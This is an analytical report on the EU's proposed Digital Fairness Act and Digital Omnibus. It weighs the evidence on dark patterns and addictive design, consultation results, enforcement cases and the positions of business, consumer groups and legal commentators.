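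The authors checked whether EU law covered each of the patterns found by the 2022 study and the sweep. They did not visit websites or survey consumers themselves. Fake timers, disguised advertising and fake reviews are on the UCPD's blacklist. The Consumer Rights Directive covers pre-ticked extras, the GDPR covers several tricks for obtaining consent, and the UCPD's general ban covers everything else. The authors reasoned that if the patterns were still common, the authorities were not enforcing the law.

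Some of the study's criticisms of the earlier evidence are convincing. Only 29 of the sites in the 2022 study were shops or marketplaces. A countdown timer is deceptive only if nothing changes when it reaches zero, and the researchers documented this in just one example, so some of the other timers may have marked real deadlines, such as the end of an auction. Messages such as "10 people are viewing this offer" may also be true. The authorities did not name the shops in the sweep, so nobody can check the cases or tell how many customers the offenders had.

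Kühling and Sauerborn also object to treating "dark pattern" as a legal category. A broad definition would cover supermarkets placing tempting goods where impatient shoppers will see them, which nobody proposes to ban. This is a good reason not to read the 97% figure as a rate of lawbreaking.

The conclusion that the law already covers most patterns is weaker than it first looks, because many of the individual findings are conditional. Nagging is illegal "above a certain threshold". Messages about other shoppers' activity are "not expressly prohibited" but can be misleading. Confirmshaming, or wording a refusal so that the customer feels foolish or guilty for choosing it, is illegal only in exceptional cases. A lawyer can fairly say that the UCPD reaches all of these practices, but an official deciding whether to spend a year on a case would want to know how likely a court is to agree.

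Kühling and Sauerborn accept much of this. They write that unclear rules are harder to enforce, which helps neither consumers nor honest businesses, and they recommend adding specific practices to the blacklist case by case. The DFA's list of ten dark patterns roughly follows that approach, although they oppose a blanket ban on confirmshaming. They also suggest that traders who use scarcity or activity messages might have to keep records showing that the messages are true, since customers cannot check this themselves.

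The study covers dark patterns in online retail, with little on endless scrolling or loot boxes, so citing it against the DFA as a whole goes beyond its evidence.

### Why the studies disagree

| Work | Material | What it assesses | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 behavioural study | 75 popular websites and apps, plus experiments | Presence of any of some 18 dark patterns; effect on choices | Commission |
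| 2022 sweep | 399 online shops | Presence of three dark patterns | Public authorities |
| 2024 Fitness Check | Surveys, consultations and earlier studies | Losses, compliance costs and how well three directives work | Commission |
| 2024 retailers' study | EU legislation and case law | Whether some existing rule could reach each pattern | Three retail associations |

The disagreement is mostly about whether to ask if the law could apply to a practice, as Kühling and Sauerborn did, or if it works, as the Commission did. A general ban that nobody manages to use would meet the retailers' test but not the Commission's.

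The associations represent companies that would have to pay for new duties, and the Commission was evaluating laws that it had a political mandate to extend. Each side's admissions against its own interest are therefore more credible than its main conclusions. These admissions show that the two sides agree on most of the facts. The retailers' paper accepts that dark patterns are common and that vague rules hinder enforcement, and the Commission accepts that enforcement is poor and that some of the practices may already be illegal.

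Project DISCO, a blog run by the technology trade group CCIA, argues for a stricter standard, under which the EU would legislate only where there is "concrete, measurable evidence" that existing law does not adequately address a harm. None of the four works in the table quite provides such evidence. A better study would take a sample of harmful designs, have lawyers sort them by how clearly current law bans them, and estimate the losses from each group.

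### Newer evidence on addictive design

The older studies concentrated on purchases, but one of the DFA's main additions concerns the time people spend on digital services. An experiment with 76 Netflix users in the United States, published by Brennan Schaffner and colleagues in 2025, is more relevant to that addition. It tested the effect of turning off autoplay, which starts the next episode automatically. Daily viewing and average session length both fell significantly, but participants were split on whether autoplay's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

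This is decent evidence that autoplay changes behaviour, so an off switch could help the people who use it. But the researchers had their participants turn autoplay off. Article 17 of the DFA would leave that to the user, and an experiment of this kind cannot show how many people would do it. It also doesn't establish that the extra viewing was harmful. The study had only 76 participants, all American, so the size of the effect in Europe is uncertain too.

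Better enforcement of existing consumer law would not obviously achieve the same result either, because autoplay does not usually deceive anyone, and a streaming service that offers no way to turn it off probably breaks no specific rule today.

### What the 2025 consultation adds

The Commission received 3,341 responses to its public consultation on the DFA, which closed in October 2025. The Commission's summary report, *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), excludes 1,594 that seemed to belong to a single campaign, along with a few duplicates and invalid entries. Of the remaining 1,733, consumers sent 74%, business associations 8% and large companies 5%.

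| Topic | New binding rules | More effective enforcement | No action | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark patterns | 72% | 31% | 6% | 3% |
| Addictive design | 70% | 26% | 7% | 6% |
| Unfair personalisation | 70% | 27% | 8% | 5% |
| Influencer marketing | 68% | 29% | 6% | 7% |
| Digital contracts | 27% | 23% | 7% | 52% |
| Price-related marketing | 25% | 22% | 7% | 54% |

Respondents could tick more than one answer, so the table does not record a choice between new rules and enforcement. It also does not measure European opinion, as the Commission warns. Of the consumers who gave a country, 38% lived in the Netherlands, which has about 4% of the EU's population. Several consumers used the open questions to ask for continued access to video games they had bought, so gamers may have been overrepresented.

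Everyone in the campaign supported binding rules on dark patterns, so counting their responses with the others would have raised support from 72% to 85%.

The Commission highlighted 70% support for binding rules when it presented the consultation results to a parliamentary committee in January 2026, according to the Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *EU Parliament Debates Digital Fairness Act Consultation* (2026). That figure is accurate for dark patterns, addictive design and a few other topics, but not for digital contracts, the topic that includes subscriptions. Just over half of respondents had no opinion on contracts. Among those who had one, far more wanted binding rules than wanted nothing done, but 27% support is a weak mandate for the new subscription rules.

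Among respondents who wanted some EU action on dark patterns, the share who thought a given practice required it ranged from 14% to 22% for large companies and from 32% to 73% for small and medium-sized ones, depending on the practice. Only 50 large companies and 41 smaller ones answered, so the exact figures mean little. Still, the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on the idea that business as a whole opposes new rules, which could protect honest small shops from losing sales to competitors that use fake timers.

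The consultation also asked whether consumer law could be made cheaper to follow without reducing protection. 26% of respondents said yes, 6% said no and the rest had no opinion. Of the 453 who said yes, 53% supported "rebalancing" the right to withdraw from digital media subscriptions, and 47% supported lighter information duties for repeat transactions. Every measure the Commission listed had majority support even among consumers, but only 184 consumers answered this question, and they had already agreed that simplification was possible.

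### What authorities have achieved

In its Fitness Check, the European Commission found too few court rulings that apply the directives to online practices, and concluded that this leaves consumer law "largely underused". Anyone who brought a test case would run considerable risks and face a difficult burden of proof.

The Italian competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into Facebook in April 2018 and fined the company €10 million that November. Half of the fine was for telling new users that the service was free without properly explaining that Facebook would make money from their data. The other half was for preselecting the sharing of users' data with other websites and apps, which the authority considered an aggressive practice. In January 2020 a court in Rome upheld the first half but annulled the second, because it was not persuaded that the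 design had unduly influenced users' choices. Italy's highest administrative court confirmed this outcome in March 2021.

The case took almost three years, and the part about a misleading statement was upheld while the part about interface design was not. The remaining fine of €5 million was roughly what Facebook earned in an hour in 2018. It was also the most that Italian law then allowed for one practice, so the authority could not have imposed a larger fine for it, however clear the rule had been. EU law has since raised the ceiling for coordinated cross-border cases.

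The DSA has a shorter record, but the Commission has more power under it. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. The deceptive blue checkmark was one of three breaches, alongside failures to open up X's advertising archive and its data to researchers. Even before any appeal, that was not much quicker than the Italian authority and the courts together.

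Another DSA case went much faster. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people in France and Spain with points for watching and liking videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August, 105 days after the case began, it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. Although the rules that applied were fairly general, the case is only limited evidence that a determined regulator doesn't need a specific ban on addictive features. The Commission's strongest point was that TikTok had launched the programme without first submitting a risk assessment, a procedural failure that is easy to prove. TikTok also gave way before any court had to decide whether the rewards were addictive.

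### Would clearer rules be enforced?

Duball reports that McGrath attributes the scarcity of enforcement to national authorities not finding the law clear and solid enough to act on. His account is second-hand, he is the politician responsible for the new bill, and authorities with small budgets have their own reasons to blame the law. But his explanation matches the Fitness Check, and the Italian case shows what the authorities feared.

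Unclear rules do not explain every violation, though. The UCPD's blacklist has banned false claims that an offer is about to expire since the directive took effect in 2007, and an official can test a suspicious timer by returning to the page the next day. Yet 15 years later the sweep found fake timers in 42 of 399 shops. Redrafting the rule would not have prevented these. The authorities planned to contact the offending traders afterwards, and checking the same shops again would be an easy way to measure how much enforcing a clear rule reduces violations.

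Whether a practice calls for new rules or better enforcement therefore depends on the practice. For fake timers, the existing rule is adequate and the problem is enforcement. For nagging or a manipulative layout, enforcement almost requires a clearer rule, because few authorities will repeatedly risk three years of litigation over a phrase that a court may read differently. When a company charges a customer after a free trial that it properly explained, there is usually no breach to punish, so enforcement cannot replace new rules. *Digitalregeln* (digital rules) (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) includes a statement by the law professor Christoph Busch that the DFA closes gaps left by the DSA and the AI Act. His examples are influencer marketing, virtual currencies in games and AI agents that shop for people. Only the last is a gap in a strong sense, because consumer law already covers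 many influencers and, on the authorities' reading, virtual currencies.

Kühling and Sauerborn also suggest official guidance, which authorities could introduce quickly. According to the European Commission, authorities and companies think highly of its existing guidelines, but these give traders too little reason to comply because they are not binding. Guidance may be enough for companies that want to obey the law and cannot work out how, but it does little about companies that know they are unlikely to be sued.

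Clearer rules would also let authorities complete more cases on the same budget. For example, an authority with 100 working days a year for dark patterns could complete 50 cases if proving a blacklisted practice takes two days, but only two cases if proving manipulation under the general ban takes 50. Moving a common trick onto the blacklist would therefore multiply the number of traders who face a real chance of a penalty. The authority would still need the 100 days, however. The Commission's proposed powers would add capacity for the largest cross-border cases, but most of the 399 shops in the sweep would probably remain the responsibility of national authorities, whose budgets are set by national governments.

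## The positions of industry and consumer organisations

Most business associations oppose the DFA or want it cut back, but they support stronger cross-border enforcement under a revised CPC Regulation. Consumer organisations want both laws. Several of them would make the DFA stricter, and they oppose much of the Digital Omnibus.

Public statements by these groups are good evidence of what they want. They can also expose drafting problems, because an association's lawyers read a bill for anything that might hurt its members. They are poor evidence of the size of a cost or harm. By the day after the launch, SMEunited (a European association of crafts and small firms), CCIA and three retail associations had complained about compliance costs, but none gave a figure. The consumer side has no independent estimate either. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist of demands from the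 consumer organisation BEUC, uses the Commission's figure, a loss of at least €7.9 billion a year. McGrath now puts the losses at about €10.3 billion, according to ZDFheute's *Digital Fairness Act gegen Online-Tricks* (2026) (the DFA against online tricks).

### Enforcing existing law first

Businesses most often argue that the EU should enforce its existing consumer law before writing more. Davide Galli, SMEunited's president, said on launch day that Europe does not lack rules on dark patterns: "What it lacks is enforcement." According to Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Apple, Google and TikTok had made the same argument in the Commission's 2025 consultation, saying that existing EU law already addressed the harms.

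Industry associations take different positions on the DFA. In *A Digital Fairness Act* (2025), Bitkom, the German digital industry association, complained of weak enforcement and too little guidance on what terms such as "dark pattern" mean. In *Digital fairness through simplification* (2025), AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, wanted a DFA that would streamline the rulebook. DIGITALEUROPE and the other signatories of a March 2026 letter went further and asked the Commission to "pause and reset". They wanted the CPC revision to come first, and no DFA until the Commission had finished its Digital Fitness Check, a review of how the EU's digital laws work together.

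DIGITALEUROPE and its co-signatories argued that companies that ignore the current rules are unlikely to obey new ones. That is probably true of a seller who knowingly runs a fake countdown. The argument is less convincing for a company whose lawyers have concluded that its nagging pop-ups are probably legal under the UCPD's general ban. A specific ban would change their advice, perhaps without any enforcement action.

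The demand to revise the CPC Regulation first also faces a legal difficulty. The Commission believes it can enforce consumer law itself only if that law applies directly, and the UCPD, as a directive, does not. On that view, legislators could pass the new deadlines and coordination rules for national authorities straight away, but the Commission could not fine anyone for a misleading advertisement until a regulation replaced the UCPD.

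Business groups could answer that a short regulation repeating the UCPD, without the digital fairness chapter, would be enough. Several of them already see some merit in a regulation. In *Digital Fairness Act Risks Adding Unnecessary Red Tape*, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv) accepts that a regulation may reduce the legal uncertainty caused by differing national versions. CCIA concedes that it might reduce divergence between countries. A short regulation would give the Commission its powers and companies a single text. However, it would do nothing about free trials or autoplay, where companies often break no enforceable rule.

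The enforcement argument also has support outside the trade associations. Alexandre de Streel of the think tank CERRE told ZDFheute that many consumer authorities have too little money, too few staff and too little knowledge of AI, and that governments must strengthen them first. This is a good reason to doubt that new rules would achieve much by themselves, but also a reason to doubt the business groups' alternative, because enforcement costs money too. SMEunited, CCIA and the retailers all called for more enforcement in November without asking governments to pay for more inspectors.

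In Germany, two official advisory bodies have taken opposite sides. A commission on competition and AI, set up by the economics ministry, recommended in April 2026 that Germany seek a moratorium on EU digital legislation and not support the DFA. The Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs (SVRV) rejected both recommendations in *A Moratorium on EU Digital Legislation Is Not a Solution* (2026). An EU moratorium would not stop national parliaments from legislating, as Germany did with its cancellation button.

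### Small savings beside many new duties

Galli said the simplification measures "seem quite insignificant among the new requirements", and the number of provisions supports him. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog finds nearly twenty new obligations in the digital fairness chapter, while the main relief measures are lighter information duties for in-app purchases, a clearer withdrawal rule for digital subscriptions and an address exemption for some advertisers. A firm with no app and no streaming service would gain nothing from the first two. The biggest simplification, one law in place of 27, mostly helps firms that sell in several countries.

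Many of the new duties would not affect such a firm either. A carpenter who sells tables from her own website, without subscriptions, personalised prices or a chatbot, would have to check the site against the longer blacklist. If she paid an influencer to show off a table, she would also have to make sure the post carried the right label. The rules on loot boxes, endless feeds, virtual queues and renewals would not apply to her. SMEunited asks legislators to concentrate new obligations on "the platforms and business models where the risks lie", and much of the chapter already does this through the subjects it covers.

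The retail associations EuroCommerce, Ecommerce Europe and Independent Retail Europe complain that the publicity about gaming, influencers and social media obscures how much of the DFA would apply to ordinary shops. They had also hoped for changes to Article 6a of the Price Indication Directive, which the package leaves unchanged. That article requires a shop announcing a price reduction to state the lowest price it charged in at least the previous 30 days. If a shop cuts the price of a €100 jacket to €80 for one weekend and then raises it again, it cannot advertise €80 as a 20% reduction two weeks later, because €80 was the lowest price in that period.

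The retailers say this rule fragments the single market and limits price cuts that would benefit consumers. But the rule also stops shops from raising a price for a few days to announce a discount. Repealing it would be deregulation, but legislators could probably make it easier to apply while keeping that protection. The current package would give retailers new duties and no relief from the rule, which they have complained about for years.

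The associations also object to what they call a "highly restrictive approach" to price comparisons. Shops often compare their price with the manufacturer's recommended price, which is useful if other shops charge that price but misleading if none do. They say that the restrictions would undermine legitimate business models but give no example, so their objection is hard to assess.

Germany's two press publishers' associations, BDZV and MVFP, warned of a "dangerous restriction" on the business models of the digital press, according to the news service epd medien. They object to new information duties and to bans on successful subscription designs. Free trials are probably part of their concern, because the DFA would require readers to actively accept before a trial became a paid contract.

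Publishers point out, and consumer groups tend to overlook, that asking trial readers to confirm their subscriptions could also end some that readers wanted to keep. In a hypothetical case, 40 of every 100 trial readers now go on to pay, 15 of them only because they forgot to cancel. Under the DFA the publisher would lose those 15, as the Commission intends. It might also lose five who wanted to stay but missed the email asking them to confirm. Those five could sign up again, so they would lose little, but a small newspaper might notice the missing income. Keeping the income from the other 15 would be harder to justify, even on press-freedom grounds.

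### Honest companies and the conduct of others

SMEunited says small firms suffer from manipulative practices rather than cause them, because traders who ignore the rules, particularly those from outside the EU, can undercut small firms. Galli says new rules would burden only "businesses that already comply". Bitkom (2026) also criticises the additional bureaucracy and wants authorities to apply existing rules more consistently. In its fuller reaction, reported by epd medien, Bitkom singles out traders from non-EU countries.

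This argument works better against the parts of the DFA that require companies to do something than against the parts that ban a practice. A shop that has never used fake stock warnings can obey a ban on them at almost no cost, though it may pay a lawyer to check its website. But an honest company that sells subscriptions would have to send renewal reminders and provide an online way to cancel, just like a company that had trapped its customers for years. SMEunited and the retailers would therefore have a stronger case if they used the argument against the reminders rather than the blacklist.

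Foreign competition makes the problem worse. If an EU shop pays to comply and an overseas seller does not, every new duty, however sensible, widens the gap between their costs. To address this, the Commission's CPC revision would require companies from outside the EU to name a legal representative inside it. This would give authorities someone to contact, but it is unclear whether they could collect a fine from a seller with no money or staff in Europe.

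The evidence does not support blaming foreign traders for most dark patterns. The 2022 behavioural study found them on nearly all of the most popular sites and apps. The authorities' sweep that year found them in many online shops but did not name the shops, so nobody can tell how many were small, otherwise honest or based in the EU. SMEunited may well be right that craft businesses are rarely to blame, but it has offered no data. It could check a sample of its members' websites without much difficulty.

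### Bans that reach too far

Alexandre Roure of CCIA objects that the DFA's ban on nagging people to change their minds "could even capture reminders to enable multi-factor authentication", which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Peters reports that Roure also mentions security warnings and prompts to review privacy settings.

The objection is plausible because an authority would not have to prove that a blacklisted practice was likely to deceive or manipulate anyone. An email provider that asked a user five times to turn on two-step login would have repeatedly prompted them to reconsider a choice, even if its reasons were good.

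Companies design their products around what their lawyers say the text permits, and a cautious lawyer might advise fewer security reminders, even though no sensible authority would make them its first case. The DFA also treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, which makes it harder to argue that a security prompt is unrelated to commerce.

CCIA has found a real drafting problem, but legislators could fix it with a one-sentence exception for prompts that protect the user's security and bring the trader no extra data or sales. They would have to draft it carefully, because a looser exception could let a social network invite people to "review" their privacy settings every week in the hope that they would eventually allow more tracking. The narrow exception would still cover the email provider's prompts about two-step login, so the problem is a poor reason to reject the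 ban on nagging.

IAB Europe, the digital advertising industry's association, made a similar objection a year before publication. In *The Digital Fairness Act and the EU's Simplification Paradox*, its policy manager, Talavera de la Esperanza (2025), criticised the idea of restricting advertising that exploits "negative mental states". She argued that companies would have to process sensitive data to identify people in such states, and could not lawfully do so without explicit consent. In her view, the restriction would in effect ban personalised advertising.

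Whether she was right depends on the kind of rule. If the law forbade showing certain ads to people who are depressed, a company would have to find out who is depressed. But if it forbade using signs of depression to choose ads, the company could comply by ignoring those signs, and would need less data than before. Article 12 is a rule of the second kind for sensitive data, and the Commission left out the wider restriction that IAB Europe feared.

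Talavera de la Esperanza also wanted the EU to leave influencers to self-regulation. She pointed to AdEthics, an industry initiative that McGrath has endorsed. A voluntary scheme can train influencers who want to behave well, but it has much less power over those who do not join. The labels that the DFA prescribes would apply to them too.

### What consumer groups think of the DFA

BEUC announced its support for the DFA on 10 November, the day before the Commission published the proposal. Its director general, Agustín Reyna, called the DFA "a much-needed tool to give consumers back control" of their time and money online, and BEUC asked Parliament and the Council to firmly support its aims. BEUC also promised to comment on the published text. The statement is therefore good evidence that BEUC supports the DFA's purpose, but it gives little indication of BEUC's view of individual articles.

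BEUC's earlier demands give a better idea of where it might want changes. All seven headings in its March checklist have some counterpart in the proposal, from in-app purchases to contracts made by AI, but the provisions are often weaker than BEUC wanted. In the full version of the checklist, BEUC asked legislators to ban premium virtual currencies, paid loot boxes and pay-to-win features. The Commission would ban the last two only for minors, and would keep virtual currencies switched off for minors until a parent agrees.

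BEUC wants a general ban on loot boxes because it considers them "a gateway from gaming to gambling". This does not quite justify banning them for adults, who can legally gamble in most of Europe. But licensed gambling companies usually have to offer safeguards such as spending limits. Under the DFA, a game that sold loot boxes to adults would have to disclose the odds and provide an off switch. A compulsory spending limit would be a compromise between these requirements and a ban, and would help the players who lose the most.

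Meineck finds it inconsistent that the DFA would protect vulnerable adults as well as minors from harmful personalised prices, but only minors from loot boxes. The difference is hard to defend in principle, but there is a practical reason for it. A game company can check a player's age but cannot easily check whether they are gullible or recently bereaved. The price rule avoids this problem by applying only when the trader knows about the vulnerability. A similar clause for loot boxes would help a player who had told the company about a gambling problem, and perhaps one whose spending made the problem obvious.

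Digital rights groups asked for more than BEUC and are less satisfied. In *A fair digital future at risk*, the EDRi network called for a "grey list" alongside the blacklist, covering practices that count as unfair unless the trader proves otherwise. This would have suited designs such as activity messages, which may be true or false, because the trader holds the evidence. EDRi also wanted companies to obtain explicit consent for tracking, personalised pricing and features that use algorithms to hold people's attention, rather than leave people to opt out.

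Predictably, EDRi was disappointed that the off switch in Article 17 is an opt-out. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal told Stroebele Romero that practices which harm everybody should be illegal for everybody, with extra protection for children where they need it. She also asked why the Commission had just criticised TikTok's recommendation system but left similar practices elsewhere without equally clear rules. The Commission replied that adults enjoy some of these features. That is reasonable for exercise streaks but less persuasive for an endless feed, which many users say they want to escape. Legislators could set different defaults for the two.

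The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, concentrates on privacy. Its *Getting Digital Fairness Right* (2026) calls for the DFA to ban "pay-for-privacy" schemes, in which people must accept tracking or pay a fee. It also calls for the law to recognise automatic privacy signals from browsers and phones, and to treat banners that override them as unfair. The Commission put browser signals in the Digital Omnibus instead. This would give privacy campaigners something they have asked for, although the signals would be more useful with EFF's ban on overriding them.

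The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) had prepared for the DFA in detail. Its 69-page position paper, *Verbraucherrecht digital fair* (digitally fair consumer law, 2025), begins its proposals with dark patterns. In its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Verbraucher(vertrags)rechte digital fair gestalten* (2026), vzbv gives its aim as a consumer-friendly revision of the directives.

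### The same groups on the Digital Omnibus

BEUC's view of the Omnibus is nearly the opposite of its view of the DFA. In *EU's plan to simplify digital laws to benefit mainly large companies*, BEUC objected that companies could use people's personal data to develop and run AI systems without asking for consent. It argued that this would "only benefit companies with access to large data sets" and put European start-ups at a further disadvantage.

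Start-ups as well as large platforms would benefit if they no longer had to obtain consent to train models on their customers' messages. But a social network with years of posts from hundreds of millions of people has far more material to use, so the change could easily increase its lead. Business groups seldom discuss this possibility when they describe simplification as help for European companies.

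BEUC also regretted that the Commission had proposed the changes without an evidence-based approach or comprehensive consultation. The signatories of the March letter made much the same complaint about the DFA. Each side applies a stricter standard of evidence to the proposal it opposes. Both complaints are partly justified, although the DFA did at least receive a full impact assessment.

BEUC and EDRi support the DFA and oppose the Omnibus for the same reason. They judge both by how well they protect people, and in their view the DFA would add protections while the Omnibus would mostly remove them. EDRi linked the two in October 2025, before the Commission had proposed either. In the summary of its submission, EDRi called for a strong DFA to reinforce the EU's digital rules "against growing deregulatory pressure".

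Many business groups take the opposite position because they judge both proposals mainly by what companies would have to do. In meetings in Strasbourg in November 2026 that covered the Omnibus, AmCham EU's members told MEPs that a simpler framework could strengthen Europe's competitiveness. Talavera de la Esperanza wanted the EU to deal with cookie banners in the Omnibus and keep them out of consumer law.

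Consumer groups do not reject simplification altogether. BEUC and other organisations argue in their *Joint call for an ambitious Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that clearer consumer rules would strengthen Europe's competitiveness. McGrath makes the same argument, which applies better to the DFA's specific bans than to its vaguer phrases.

The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body that includes employers, workers and other civil society groups, supports simplification but says that "under no circumstances" may it undermine consumer protection. The presence of employers on the committee suggests that this principle is not especially controversial. The dispute is over whether particular changes, such as a new definition of personal data, undermine protection or only simplify the rules.

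### Agreement on cross-border enforcement

Before the Commission had drafted either bill, business and consumer organisations jointly asked it to review the CPC Regulation swiftly. In *Stepping up enforcement of consumer rules will ensure a level playing field* (2025), BEUC, BusinessEurope and EuroCommerce wrote that enforcement was insufficient and faced a growing number of obstacles, including a lack of resources. BusinessEurope is the main European employers' federation, so the alliance was fairly broad.

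The signatories had partly different reasons. BEUC wanted consumers to benefit from rights they already had in law, while the business groups wanted protection from competitors who break the rules. Agence Europe's *EuroCommerce, BusinessEurope and BEUC urge European Commission to modernise its consumer protection* highlights their complaint about "rogue traders and third-country marketplaces". A single investigation of a large overseas marketplace could satisfy all the signatories.

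A year later, the partners were pursuing their own priorities. EuroCommerce (2026) wanted joint actions involving every member state to be easier to start, and cited a German retail association's report on the effects of Temu and Shein, two online marketplaces with Chinese roots. EuroCommerce's director general, Christel Delberghe, called EU consumer rules "very strong already" (EUbusiness, *EuroCommerce calls for stronger enforcement of consumer protection law*). In *Now is the time to strengthen cooperation* (2026), BEUC and ECC-Net, a network of advice centres for people who shop across borders, asked for closer and more structured cooperation between authorities and the organisations that detect suspected breaches.

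The proposed revision would give business groups the legal representative for non-EU companies, while BEUC expects it to bring a clearer and larger role for organisations that alert authorities to suspected breaches. After the launch, SMEunited expressed "careful optimism" and praised the plans for faster coordinated action and more harmonised penalties. It wants the revision to respect existing case law and private enforcement through lawsuits by competitors and associations.

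The agreement is weakest on the Commission's power to fine. The retailers accept a stronger role for the Commission in EU-wide cases if its powers are "clearly defined and proportionate". CCIA supports cross-border cooperation through the revision, but it criticises overlapping authorities and highlights the ceiling of 6% of turnover. CCIA has more to lose from this part than the retailers because large technology companies are the most likely targets of Commission cases. The ceiling may be less alarming than it sounds, as ZDFheute notes that fines under comparable digital laws such as the DSA have so far stayed well below the maximum.

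The three signatories also did not settle how much new law the authorities should enforce. EuroCommerce supports stronger enforcement of the existing rules, while BEUC wants the same powers applied to a longer list of prohibitions.

### Whose demands the Commission met

Several associations said what they wanted before publication, which makes it possible to compare their demands with the proposal.

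| Demand before publication | Who made it | What the Commission proposed | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the CPC Regulation | BEUC, BusinessEurope and EuroCommerce | Revision with new powers and deadlines | Yes |
| Pause the DFA and revise the CPC Regulation first | DIGITALEUROPE and co-signatories | Both on the same day | No |
| Do not expand the blacklist | DIGITALEUROPE and co-signatories | Ten dark patterns added | No |
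| Do not extend DSA-style duties to all online businesses | DIGITALEUROPE and co-signatories | Bans on deceptive design and some profiling extended | No |
| Do not restrict ads according to consumers' vulnerability | IAB Europe | Limits for minors and sensitive data only | Mostly |
| Leave influencers to self-regulation | IAB Europe | Compulsory labels | No |
| Show in-game prices in real money | BEUC | Article 14 | Yes |
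| Ban paid loot boxes and pay-to-win | BEUC | Ban for minors | Partly |
| Require consent for attention-holding features | EDRi | Off switch for adults; ban for minors in the KIDS Act | Partly |

The business groups failed to stop the DFA or keep it narrow, but they did better on the rules for adults. The Commission did not restrict most personalised advertising, and it let adults opt out where EDRi had wanted an opt-in. Consumer groups got rules on nearly every subject they had raised, though the strictest versions often applied only to children.

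Even where the proposal matches a demand, lobbying may not be the cause. Kim van Sparrentak, the Green MEP, told Parliament's consumer protection committee that the technology companies had asked for exactly this opt-out approach. But at a conference in early 2025, Maria-Myrto Kanellopoulou, who heads the Commission's consumer law unit, had already mentioned letting people turn off addictive features. Her remark appears in BHRRC's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*, a summary of research by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. When she spoke, the Commission was also considering switching the features off by default.

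The companies may therefore have helped to remove the stricter option, though the weaker one may not have been their idea. The Commission said that a default-off rule could disrupt business models and the consumer experience. This explanation is consistent with company influence, but officials may also have reached the same view by themselves. BEUC's successes are no easier to attribute. For example, national consumer authorities called for real-money prices in games in March 2025, a year before BEUC included this demand in its checklist.

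## Assessments by legal scholars, commentators and lawmakers

Most commentators without a commercial interest have assessed either the DFA or the Digital Omnibus, but few have compared the two. Early legal commentators are fairly favourable to the DFA, though they mainly value clearer rules and stronger enforcement rather than fewer rules. Lawyers have been more critical of the Omnibus, and several doubt that it would simplify much.

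### Legal commentary on the DFA

Sibony and colleagues published their analysis on the morning the proposal came out and put off judging the rules on AI agents and personalised prices. They write that a regulation "may" reduce differences in how countries interpret the law. This caution is justified, because judges in Warsaw and Madrid could still disagree about what a trader knows "with reasonable certainty" until one of them asked the Court of Justice, which takes about a year and a half to answer.

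Their complaint that the title is a misnomer has a practical side, because a doorstep seller of double glazing could easily assume that a Digital Fairness Act was irrelevant. They accept that a title can send a political message, but point out that "digital fairness" is already the heading of the DFA's third chapter. Any further emphasis could go in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles.

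Their proposal to let the Commission update the whole blacklist would have larger effects. It would move the updating power from Articles 10 and 17 to Article 5, which contains the general ban. They argued for an updating power in an earlier paper, so it is no surprise that they welcome this one.

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog is more doubtful about the power and raises the question of what counts as an essential part of the law. That question would be harder to answer if the power covered the whole blacklist, since the Commission could then ban almost any sales technique outright. As a compromise, the DFA could set conditions, such as requiring the Commission to show that authorities in several countries had already found a practice unfair under the general ban. Companies would then get some warning before a design became illegal.

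The blog relies on recital 5 of the DFA for its view that enforcement is the real reason for choosing a regulation. The rest of the package supports this reading. The Consumer Rights Directive also exists in 27 national versions, but the Commission has left it as a directive. If the main aim had been to end national differences, the Commission could have converted that law too.

By the Commission's own reasoning, this split would let it pursue a large streaming company for failing to send renewal reminders, which the DFA would require, but not for lacking the online withdrawal function, which comes from the Consumer Rights Directive. National authorities would have to enforce the withdrawal requirement.

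The blog also considers 12 months too short for companies to redesign their interfaces. An unrealistic deadline can lead to a late postponement, as happened with the AI Act. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, governments gave final approval to postponing the Act's high-risk rules on 29 June, about five weeks before they were due to start. Companies that had prepared for the original date gained little from the delay. Setting a longer deadline in the DFA from the start would be simpler than postponing it in a later omnibus.

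### Whether the Omnibus simplifies

A study of the Omnibus commissioned by Parliament's committee on the internal market and consumer protection appeared in February 2026. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026), in *A Digital Omnibus*, distinguish administrative simplification, such as letting a company report a cyberattack once instead of three times, from changes to the substance of the law. Changing what counts as personal data is substantive, because people could lose rights.

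The same test works for the consumer package. The lighter information duties for in-app purchases are almost purely administrative, while the new withdrawal rules for streaming could be substantive. Legislators could reasonably pass administrative changes quickly and ask for a full impact assessment of substantive ones.

The French think tank Renaissance Numérique reached a similar view. In *Rethinking the Digital Omnibus*, Narzul and Lucas (2026) accept that EU digital law has become dense and fragmented and that simplifying it is a legitimate aim, but object that several of its proposals go beyond clarifying the law and cutting burdens, and affect the balance between competing interests in privacy, cybersecurity and AI.

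An article on Verfassungsblog (2026), an academic site on constitutional law, argues that the Omnibus would make the law more complicated. It gives the definition of personal data as an example. The Commission's version would add an Article 41a to the GDPR, under which the Commission could exclude further categories of data from the definition through implementing acts (measures for carrying out a law). A company might then have to check the GDPR, the court rulings on it and the Commission's latest act to find out whether it held personal data.

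The Commission would gain the power to narrow the GDPR through the Omnibus and to lengthen the blacklist through the DFA. Parliament could veto an addition to the blacklist, but not an implementing act under Article 41a, on which national officials vote in a committee. People who worry about the Commission changing consumer law without a full debate have at least as much reason to worry about Article 41a.

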